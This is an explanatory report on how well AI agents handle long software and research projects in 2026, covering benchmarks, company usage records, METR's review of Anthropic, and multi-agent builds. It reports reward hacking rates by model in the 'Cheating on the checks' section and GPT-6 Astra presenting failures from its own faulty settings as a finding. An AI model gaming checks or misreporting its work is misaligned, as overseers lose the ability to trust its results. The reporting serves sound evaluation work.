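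SWE-Marathon's results roughly agree with METR's, though they may look bad in comparison. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 29% of 40-hour tasks and 4% of 400-hour tasks. SWE-Marathon's agents also had a time limit of 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and did not know what it was.

To find out why runs failed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records from half of the tasks. It could assign a cause to 526 failures:

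| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted work that did not function | 42% |
| Time ran out | 31% |
| Reward hacking | 15% |
| The agent stopped early | 8% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4% |

The last row understates how common weak checking was. GPT-5.5 found signs of it in 524 of the 526 failures, where better tests by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission. GPT-5.5 was one of the models under test, so its classifications are less independent than a human reviewer's. Still, they are consistent with Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents often miss their own mistakes.

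Many agents also got stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the success rate fell from 42% in runs with the least repetition of this kind to 3% in runs with the most. Summaries of earlier work didn't seem to help. In another harness, Terminus 2, agents passed 8.9% of runs without a summary and none of the 71 runs with one. Harder tasks produce longer records and therefore more summaries, so the summaries may not have caused the failures. But these runs are no evidence that current harnesses have solved the problem of a limited context window.

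### Cheating on the checks

Agents tried reward hacking in 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained a clear attempt to get around the checks. GPT-5.5 did this in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did it in only 0.5%. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers could count only cheating that left a trace.

None of the 132 submitted cheats that the reviewers identified earned a passing score. To prevent cheating, Desai and colleagues had an agent search each task for ways to pass without doing the work, and they repaired any loophole it found before accepting the task. They also restricted internet access on some tasks and looked for copied or disguised solutions. Other tests are less secure. Desai and colleagues cite research that found exploitable checks in more than 15% of the tasks in five major tests of agents that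 work through a text-based command line.

A person who orders a booking service is unlikely to prepare this carefully. If the only check is a count of customer accounts, an agent can cheat by creating the accounts itself.

### Partial success and newer models

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) divides each of its 46 tasks into parts and gives credit for each part, because an all-or-nothing score can't distinguish an agent that almost finished from one that never started. In many of the tasks, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken project, such as a program that detects extreme weather in climate data. The task score is a weighted average of the scores for the parts, and an agent passes if its task score is at least 0.95 out of 1.

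The October 2026 version covers 17 models, each with about 90 minutes per task. Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks, at 28.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each passed 15.2%. The average was 6.4%. Of all runs, 63% scored between 0.05 and 0.95, so most attempts made partial progress without passing.

The low pass rates partly result from the design. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and chose the final 46 from 120 candidates. The scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure what share of real projects an agent could finish.

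In 518 of the 660 unresolved runs, the agent ran out of time, usually with much left to do. A longer limit would presumably have helped in some of these runs. It would not have helped in 14 others, where the agents earned at least three quarters of the credit and then stopped on their own. Seven different models did this on the same task, with about 20 minutes left. They had fixed the visible faults but had not looked hard enough for hidden ones.

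Money was less of an obstacle. An average attempt cost about 11 dollars, as did one by Grok 4.5. GPT-5.4 cost about 26 dollars per task and passed only one task. The much longer runs in SWE-Marathon could cost hundreds of dollars each, still far less than several weeks of an expert's pay.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a more optimistic result in April 2026. Its MirrorCode test has 24 tasks in which agents build software from scratch, and the group says in the title of its announcement that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". This is compatible with SWE-Marathon, where the best agents also completed some projects and failed most. Desai and colleagues object that MirrorCode uses only one checking method, which makes cheating harder to rule out.

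Newer models would probably do better on both long tests. SWE-Marathon used models from the first half of 2026, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch AI's index of many tests, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 leads Astra on the software part of the index. But a few points on a general index can't be converted into a pass rate on projects that take weeks.

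### What the testers supply

These tests are good evidence about part of what an AI system must do when a human sets only the goal and the budget. An agent that builds a working payment service from a description has divided the goal into tasks, written the code and fixed its technical mistakes without help. AutoGPT could not do anything like this in 2023.

The testers handle the rest, including deciding what counts as success, which is most of interpreting the goal, and providing the computer, accounts and files. They can also restart the whole project from a clean copy, which isn't possible with the booking service. If the agent sends 300 salons a message with the wrong price, it can correct the price but can't take back the first message.

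Feedback is the other large difference. Desai and colleagues say they gave agents visible tests because the instructions might otherwise have had to be unrealistically specific. Quick feedback can partly make up for loose instructions, because a test soon shows a programmer what is wrong, and exact instructions can partly make up for slow feedback. An agent given only a goal and a budget has loose instructions and slow feedback.

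## Tests and records of real work judged by people

Employers usually judge a chart or a draft by looking at it and deciding whether they can use it, rather than by running a hidden test. When people judge agents' work this way, or track how agents perform inside a working company, the results look much weaker than a one-week time horizon would suggest.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

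In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the best agents of the time some tasks from Ho's own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. When Epoch AI published the attempt, it argued for grading such work by hand, because automatic benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks and safety testers already rely on subjective ratings of risk.

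Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

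Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models' 65% score therefore doesn't mean they were two thirds of the way to doing the job. They may also have earned it on the easier points. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

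GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it. Fable 5.1's fault was easier to spot. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

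The leading models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgment or on picking up a pattern from examples. Models seem to do much better when a task has rules and quick feedback. Mantell and Stewart also report that GPT-6 Astra, the model that misread its own experiment, won 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire, a long strategy game, at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models could hardly beat the game.

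In November, Epoch tested newer models, including Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others, on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of many tests.

This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't make a model dependable at work. It is weaker evidence about how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Eleven tasks with one attempt each make a small sample, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Epoch also chose the tasks, wrote the standard and applied it, and another employer might accept a cluttered chart. Finally, Epoch drops tasks once models master them, so the test will keep showing failures as long as any hard tasks remain. Before the October round, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually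 got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index scores agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Evaluators compare each result by hand with a human professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it as a commissioned job. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects in which its work meets that standard.

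In the first results, from late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects (six of 240), and GPT-5 automated 1.7% (about four). In roughly 46% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 36% it was incomplete or malformed. These results are compatible with METR's estimate that GPT-5's 50% time horizon is more than three and a half hours, because METR's tasks are mostly software and a program can score them, while a client may reject a design that contains no identifiable error.

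These figures are a starting point but a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which are several generations newer. The test's design remains useful because it includes only work that somebody wanted enough to pay for. It also gives no credit for a nearly finished job, and most clients wouldn't either. The projects are easier than the booking service in one way, because the client has already decided what to order.

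### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Epoch's test and the freelance projects both put agents in situations set up to test them. OpenAI has instead published records of the work its researchers give agents day to day, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). "Jagged" means that an AI system can be strong at one task and weak at another that looks no harder.

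For the September figures, OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and had an AI agent classify whether the work had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But among tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate without intervention was less than half the overall rate.

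A researcher may intervene because the agent needs help or because they had a better idea halfway through. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed would distinguish these cases by first testing the agent without help. OpenAI's records can't be used to distinguish them, and they probably understate what agents could finish alone.

By November, agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on whether a model's training run was going as it should. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after its training.

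Reliability looks much worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with forecasts, and its ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Google's figure is about 9 minutes, according to the model card (the document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers at the two companies give their agents different work, so this doesn't show that Google's agents are less reliable. OpenAI's figure grew between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

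Agents can do nearly half of three-hour tasks, but they need 12-minute tasks to succeed four times in five. If OpenAI counted success the same way for both figures, METR's curve can fit them with a slope b of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. At that slope, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means shortening the task to about a tenth of its length. With b equal to 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's tests, shortening it to a quarter would be enough. Length therefore explains less of the failure in real work than it does in METR's tests. An agent can fail at a ten-minute request because the instruction was ambiguous, it lacked a password, or the request was impossible. METR's task writers remove most such problems in advance.

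Use of agents has since grown sharply. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. In November Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000. A researcher can therefore spend more on agents in a day than the booking service's entire budget.

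OpenAI has a stake in these results because it had publicly set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, it met that goal. An AI also judged the outcomes, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that it may miss the same mistakes as the agents that did the work. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the scores too, because the remaining tasks have a clear right answer. However, a company that wanted only to impress people would be unlikely to publish a 75% failure rate.

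The trend in success rates is harder to interpret than any single figure because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. As they learn what it does well, the success rate can rise even if the agent doesn't improve. Choosing more ambitious tasks can instead hide improvement. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the real improvement.

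The records are better at showing which decisions people keep for themselves. OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. That share is a crude measure, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. However, OpenAI says directly that its staff set the priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and make the final decision to expand, halt or release a system.

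A fall in requests for human help may be more convincing than the usage figures. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers would not keep taking broken experiments to agents unless the agents usually fixed them.

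### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Although agents are unreliable when they work alone, METR found that they make a substantial difference at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

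The main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the support comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR compared how fast scores on it were rising before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
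| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two, while at 1.1 times it barely sped up. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

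METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, this means Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not account for the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

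Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

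Anthropic has reasons to prefer both a high and a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Rapid progress attracts customers and investors, but it also brings the company closer to the thresholds in its own safety rules. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

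METR went further in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic gives some reason to trust the assessment. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier risk report that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR judged the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, the framing was poor, and people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The same doubts apply to whatever part of METR's October judgment depends on interviews, and the size of that part is hard to estimate because so much of the evidence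 is hidden.

Some news coverage omitted the fact that METR's estimate concerns abilities on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, for example, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica rightly points out that it is unclear how far METR's finding extends to more complex work. Anthropic's models may be improving at double speed on benchmarks but more slowly on the kind of work that Epoch grades.

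### How unreliable agents can save so much time

The doubling at Anthropic and the failing grade at Epoch are easier to reconcile when a person checks and corrects the agent's work. Suppose a researcher has a task that takes three hours by hand. Writing instructions for an agent takes 10 minutes and checking the result takes 20. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the failures, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours of human time, or about 2.1 hours. If the researcher first spends half an hour correcting each failure, and this fixes half of them, the average falls to about 1.6 hours, and the researcher gets nearly twice as much done as by hand. The times for instructions, checks and corrections are invented but plausible for programming.

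| How the researcher works | Average human time per task |
|---|---|
| By hand | 3 hours |
| Agent tries, researcher checks and redoes failures | 2.1 hours |
| The same, with half an hour spent correcting each failure | 1.6 hours |
| Agent tries once, but checking takes three hours | 4.8 hours |

If the same agent had to do five such tasks in a row without the researcher, each depending on the one before, it would complete all five about 2% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but the researcher stops each failure from reaching the next task. The formula p^n leaves out this repair.

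The last row of the table shows when the benefit disappears. A researcher can often tell in minutes whether code runs, but checking whether an experiment measured the right thing may take longer than designing a new one. Astra's mistake with the output limit is an example. So people sensibly give agents the work that is quick to check and do the rest themselves. This makes agents more productive, but it also makes them look better in a company's usage records than in a test where they must attempt every task they are given.

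The work that researchers still do themselves limits the total gain. If coding is half of a researcher's job and agents make it five times faster, the whole job still takes 60% as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. Its researchers can also run several agents at once, which increases output as long as someone has time to review the work, but doesn't make any single agent more reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from another Epoch test that AI cannot yet do so. This is consistent with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a research team without being able to replace it.

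The less favourable part of this calculation would apply to the person who orders the booking service. OpenAI's researchers are experts who choose suitable tasks, notice when an agent has gone wrong and know how to correct it. A founder who supplies only the goal and the money does none of this, and may not be able to. Someone who has never built a payment page could examine an insecure one for three hours without finding the flaw.

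## Large projects carried out by teams of agents

In a team of agents, other agents and automatic tests check the work that a human expert would otherwise check. During 2026, companies and laboratories used such teams to build a web browser, a compiler and a video game, to repeat a published experiment, and to search DNA databases for new enzymes. Most of the teams ran for days or weeks. People still contributed a lot, in some cases more than the announcements suggest.

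### How a team divides the work

Suppose a team has to build the salon service's calendar. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a design with three roles from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor:

1. A planner reads the existing code and creates tasks. It can start sub-planners for particular areas, so a sub-planner for the calendar might write the task "refuse a second booking for the same chair at the same time".
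2. A worker takes that one task. It writes the code, tests it and adds the change to the team's shared copy of the project, without consulting other workers.
3. A judge examines the project at the end of each cycle and decides whether the team should continue. If so, the next cycle begins with fresh agents.

Fresh agents aren't distracted by old dead ends, but everything they know about the project comes from its files. If a worker's context window fills before it finishes the calendar, its replacement reads the code, the test results and any notes on approaches that failed. A test showing that the calendar still allows a double booking gives the replacement a place to start. A fault that no test or note records will probably stay in the calendar until a customer finds it.

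Cursor settled on these roles after a team of agents with equal status failed. At first, each agent claimed tasks in a shared file, which it locked so that no other agent could change it. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for a whole feature. Cursor also tried adding an agent to control quality and settle conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

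However a team divides the work, its tests limit how good the result can be. Suppose a worker gets a task right half the time, the tests never reject correct work, and each rejected task goes to a new worker until an attempt passes. If the tests miss 1% of faulty attempts, about 10 of every 1,000 accepted tasks contain a fault. If they miss 20%, about 167 do. With more workers, the team would finish sooner, but neither number would change. If workers instead got tasks right 80% of the time, tests that miss 20% of faulty attempts would let through about 48 faulty tasks per 1,000 accepted.

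### Cursor's web browser

Cursor's largest published test of this design was a browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin started it as a personal experiment in November 2025, according to an interview with him in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). A browser was a good test because it is a very large project with detailed public specifications, and anyone can see how well it displays a page.

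At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, with about 300 on each machine. The longest run lasted about a week, and the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Few of their changes conflicted, because the planners gave workers tasks that rarely overlapped.

Nobody could redirect a FastRender run after it started. "The only thing you can do is stop it," Lin told Willison. In that respect, the project is very close to a setup where a person sets a goal and can then only stop the run.

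The agents got a lot of feedback, though. Cursor included the official specifications for web pages and JavaScript (the language that makes pages interactive) in the project's files. Early on, agents compared screenshots of their browser's output with a reference image. They wrote in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistake before a program can run.

In the January demonstration, FastRender displayed pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub slowly, but well enough to use. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building the part that runs it.

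Willison also asked about code that the agents had not written. Cursor had described the project as a browser built "from scratch", but the agents relied on existing libraries to draw graphics and shape text. They also copied and modified another library, Taffy, which handles much of the page layout. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, as a stopgap until the team's own engine was ready. Lin considered some of these shortcuts unintended, but had never told the agents how much existing code they could reuse, so they did what let them progress fastest. A person who looked only at the finished page would not have known about the reused code.

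Cursor let agents add changes that didn't compile, because requiring perfect code at every step would have made thousands of agents wait for one another. According to Lin, other agents fixed these errors within a few changes, and the number of errors stayed stable. Allowing such errors is sensible in an experiment that nobody depends on, but a salon service that takes live bookings would need a separate, tested version for customers.

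Cursor never meant FastRender to compete with commercial browsers. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at the company, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it, though he thought it was better than anything earlier models could have built. In a note on Lin's article *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, of the same title, Willison (2026) recalls predicting days earlier that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. FastRender came three years before that date, though it was not a full browser because it lacked JavaScript.

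Cursor's more ordinary experiments may matter more to someone who wants usable software. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic checks but, as Lin writes, still needed careful review. In another, the smallest of the three jobs, a single long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster. Only this job had produced code that the company was ready to ship, and Cursor accepted it into its product.

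### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked for one that was compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and could compile the Linux operating system. He specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

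Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. This cost just under 20,000 dollars, about the same as the booking service's budget, not counting Carlini's time. Cursor's agents worked on a much larger scale. By the time of Willison's interview, one machine working on the browser's page styling had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours, which would cost about 125,000 dollars at the compiler project's average price per token.

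The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working version of Linux for three families of processors. It could also compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, as well as the 1993 game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

It also had serious defects:

- For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the code it generated was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The agents got around this by calling GCC.
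- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations on and all of GCC's off.
- It failed to compile some projects, so it could not replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked. The project seemed close to the limit of what the model could do.

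Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he was generally impressed and concluded that AI is automating the implementation of software, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

Carlini's team had no planner. Each agent picked what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by writing a small text file. A similar method had failed for Cursor's team of equals. It probably worked for Carlini's team because the tests already split the work into tasks. A compiler test suite contains hundreds of small programs, and each one that fails is a task that an agent can work on alone.

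This also helps explain how a model with a time horizon of about 12 hours could produce something that would take an expert weeks or months. The tests divided the project into jobs, most of which were well within the model's abilities, and showed immediately when an attempt had failed. Carlini writes that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The team got stuck when the tests no longer split the work into separate problems. Compiling Linux is a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in that selection, so each agent could work on different files and look for a different fault. Late in the project, when new features kept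 breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

In these cases, an expert noticed what had gone wrong and rescued the project. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim that no human intervened. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and some of the help they needed was surprisingly basic. The agents could not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them.

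### A shooter game in 70 loops

By autumn, researchers had moved more of this testing to the agents. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer of software around an existing harness so that one model works in three roles in turn. A planner chooses a small addition or repair, a developer makes it, and a tester examines a frozen copy of the result. Only the developer can change the project, so the tester can't fix a fault instead of reporting it. The planner then uses the test report to choose the next task.

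Yan and colleagues compared this with simply telling an agent to keep going. They used 45 tasks in which GPT-5.5 had to build a small game, scored out of 100:

| Method | Average score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 49.6 | 2.6 million |
| Three ordinary attempts in a row | 58.2 | 6.3 million |
| Two loops of planner, developer and tester | 64.8 | 5.7 million |
| Three loops | 71.5 | 8.4 million |

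Two loops scored higher than three ordinary attempts and used fewer tokens, so the extra work alone doesn't explain the improvement. Withholding the test reports from the planner lowered the score after three loops by about 6 points, and preventing it from revising its first plan lowered the score by about 8. Separate roles therefore seem to help even when the same model fills all of them.

The larger demonstration was *Fusepoint*, a shooter game that GPT-5.6 Sol built from an empty folder over several days. People restored the network or the model connection when either failed, but otherwise left the work to the agents. After 70 loops, the game was playable and had a story, combat, menus and sound.

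The instructions, which Yan and colleagues call high-level requirements, were fairly exact and settled details that a founder who asked only for "a good shooter" would leave to the agent. They described a five-minute mission in which the player captures two points in order and defuses a bomb in three stages. There had to be 18 enemies, with 3, 5 and 10 in successive areas, and separate endings for success and failure. The instructions also listed what a player should be able to observe when each part worked.

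The tester recorded 81 issues, and the agents had closed 65 of them by the end. Seventeen of the issues had reopened at some point because a later change broke something that had worked. The agents usually noticed such breakages, which is an improvement on many of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. But the count includes only faults that the tester found, and because the tester and the developer were the same model, they may well have missed some of the same faults.

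### Ten days of research with one visit a day

Agents that write software can test their work in seconds, but training an AI model takes hours, and a badly designed experiment can produce a believable wrong answer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) reports how a system built at Salesforce ran such experiments for ten days, with a person checking in once a day.

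The goal was to reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning. A model can learn from examples that an older version of itself produced, but if the examples are too old, training collapses. The original paper proposed a correction that prevents this. The agents had to show both the collapse and the correction working on a small model and a large one.

The system worked in cycles, which Nijkamp and colleagues call ticks. At each tick, a clock started the main agent. The agent read files on the state of the project, applied rules it had written in advance, decided what to do next and updated the files. The software did not let it finish until it had saved these updates. The main agent never read more than 40 lines of any log or source. It gave longer reading to workers, which returned summaries.

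Over the ten days there were 211 ticks, and the main agent lost its working context 47 times. After each loss, it read the latest record first, then the person's past decisions, the plan, the open questions and the running experiments. If the running diary was newer than the record, the diary took priority. Nijkamp and colleagues report that the agent kept track of the project through every loss.

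Cheaper models did most of the work, in 403 sessions compared with 35 for a stronger model. A more capable agent reviewed each piece of work, sent it back once if it was poor, and moved it to the stronger model only if it failed again. The agents stayed within their budget, using 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU hours allowed.

At important points, a reviewer agent that had seen none of the earlier discussion looked for reasons to reject the plan. In 30 reviews, it found seven critical flaws. In one case, a model could have passed a planned test without solving the problem. In another, a rule for stopping an experiment early would have led to comparing one method with the other during a temporary dip in the other. Both flaws resemble GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch AI, where it took the effect of a faulty setting for a real result, but here an agent caught them before they affected the conclusions.

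The campaign reproduced the published result, but having a known answer made the research easier because the agents could tell when they had gone wrong. They also redesigned the environment for the last comparison four times, and that much freedom makes it easier to reach an expected result. The reviews reduce this risk but do not remove it.

The record lists 25 escalations, or two to three a day, and nine decisions reserved for the person. The person's role was therefore closer to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user approves, than to level 5, where the user observes. Nijkamp and colleagues describe the campaign as an existence proof rather than a benchmark.

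### The search for new enzymes

Unlike these projects, Anthropic's search of DNA databases aimed to find something new, and it led to an argument about how much credit the agents deserved for the discovery.

Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21.5 hours without human input. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports from Anthropic's paper that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents created new tasks as they went. The "950 agents" in news reports were 949 sessions, which together used about a tenth as many tokens as the compiler project.

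The agents found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent noticed an evenly spaced repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

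Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some biologists object that noticing an odd group of genes is often easy, and that the discovery is working out what the genes do.

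Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an autonomous discovery by agents with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the company's other statements. The announcement limits the scientists' involvement to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

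Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues for four years without publishing the results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't read them.

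The published details support a narrower claim than Anthropic's headline. Agents apparently ran the search alone and noticed a pattern that nobody had described in print. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, reviewed the 19 reports, directed the later analysis and did the experiments. Whether Mestre's team knew of the pattern first affects who deserves credit. It would affect the agents' independence only if the team's work had reached the model or the people who wrote the brief, and no public evidence shows that it did.

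### What people supplied

| Project | Choice of problem | Specification | Existing tests and references | Harness | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A large project with visible results | "From scratch", with no rule on reusing code | Official web standards, reference images | Planners, workers and judge, after earlier designs failed | None during a run; engineers could only stop it |
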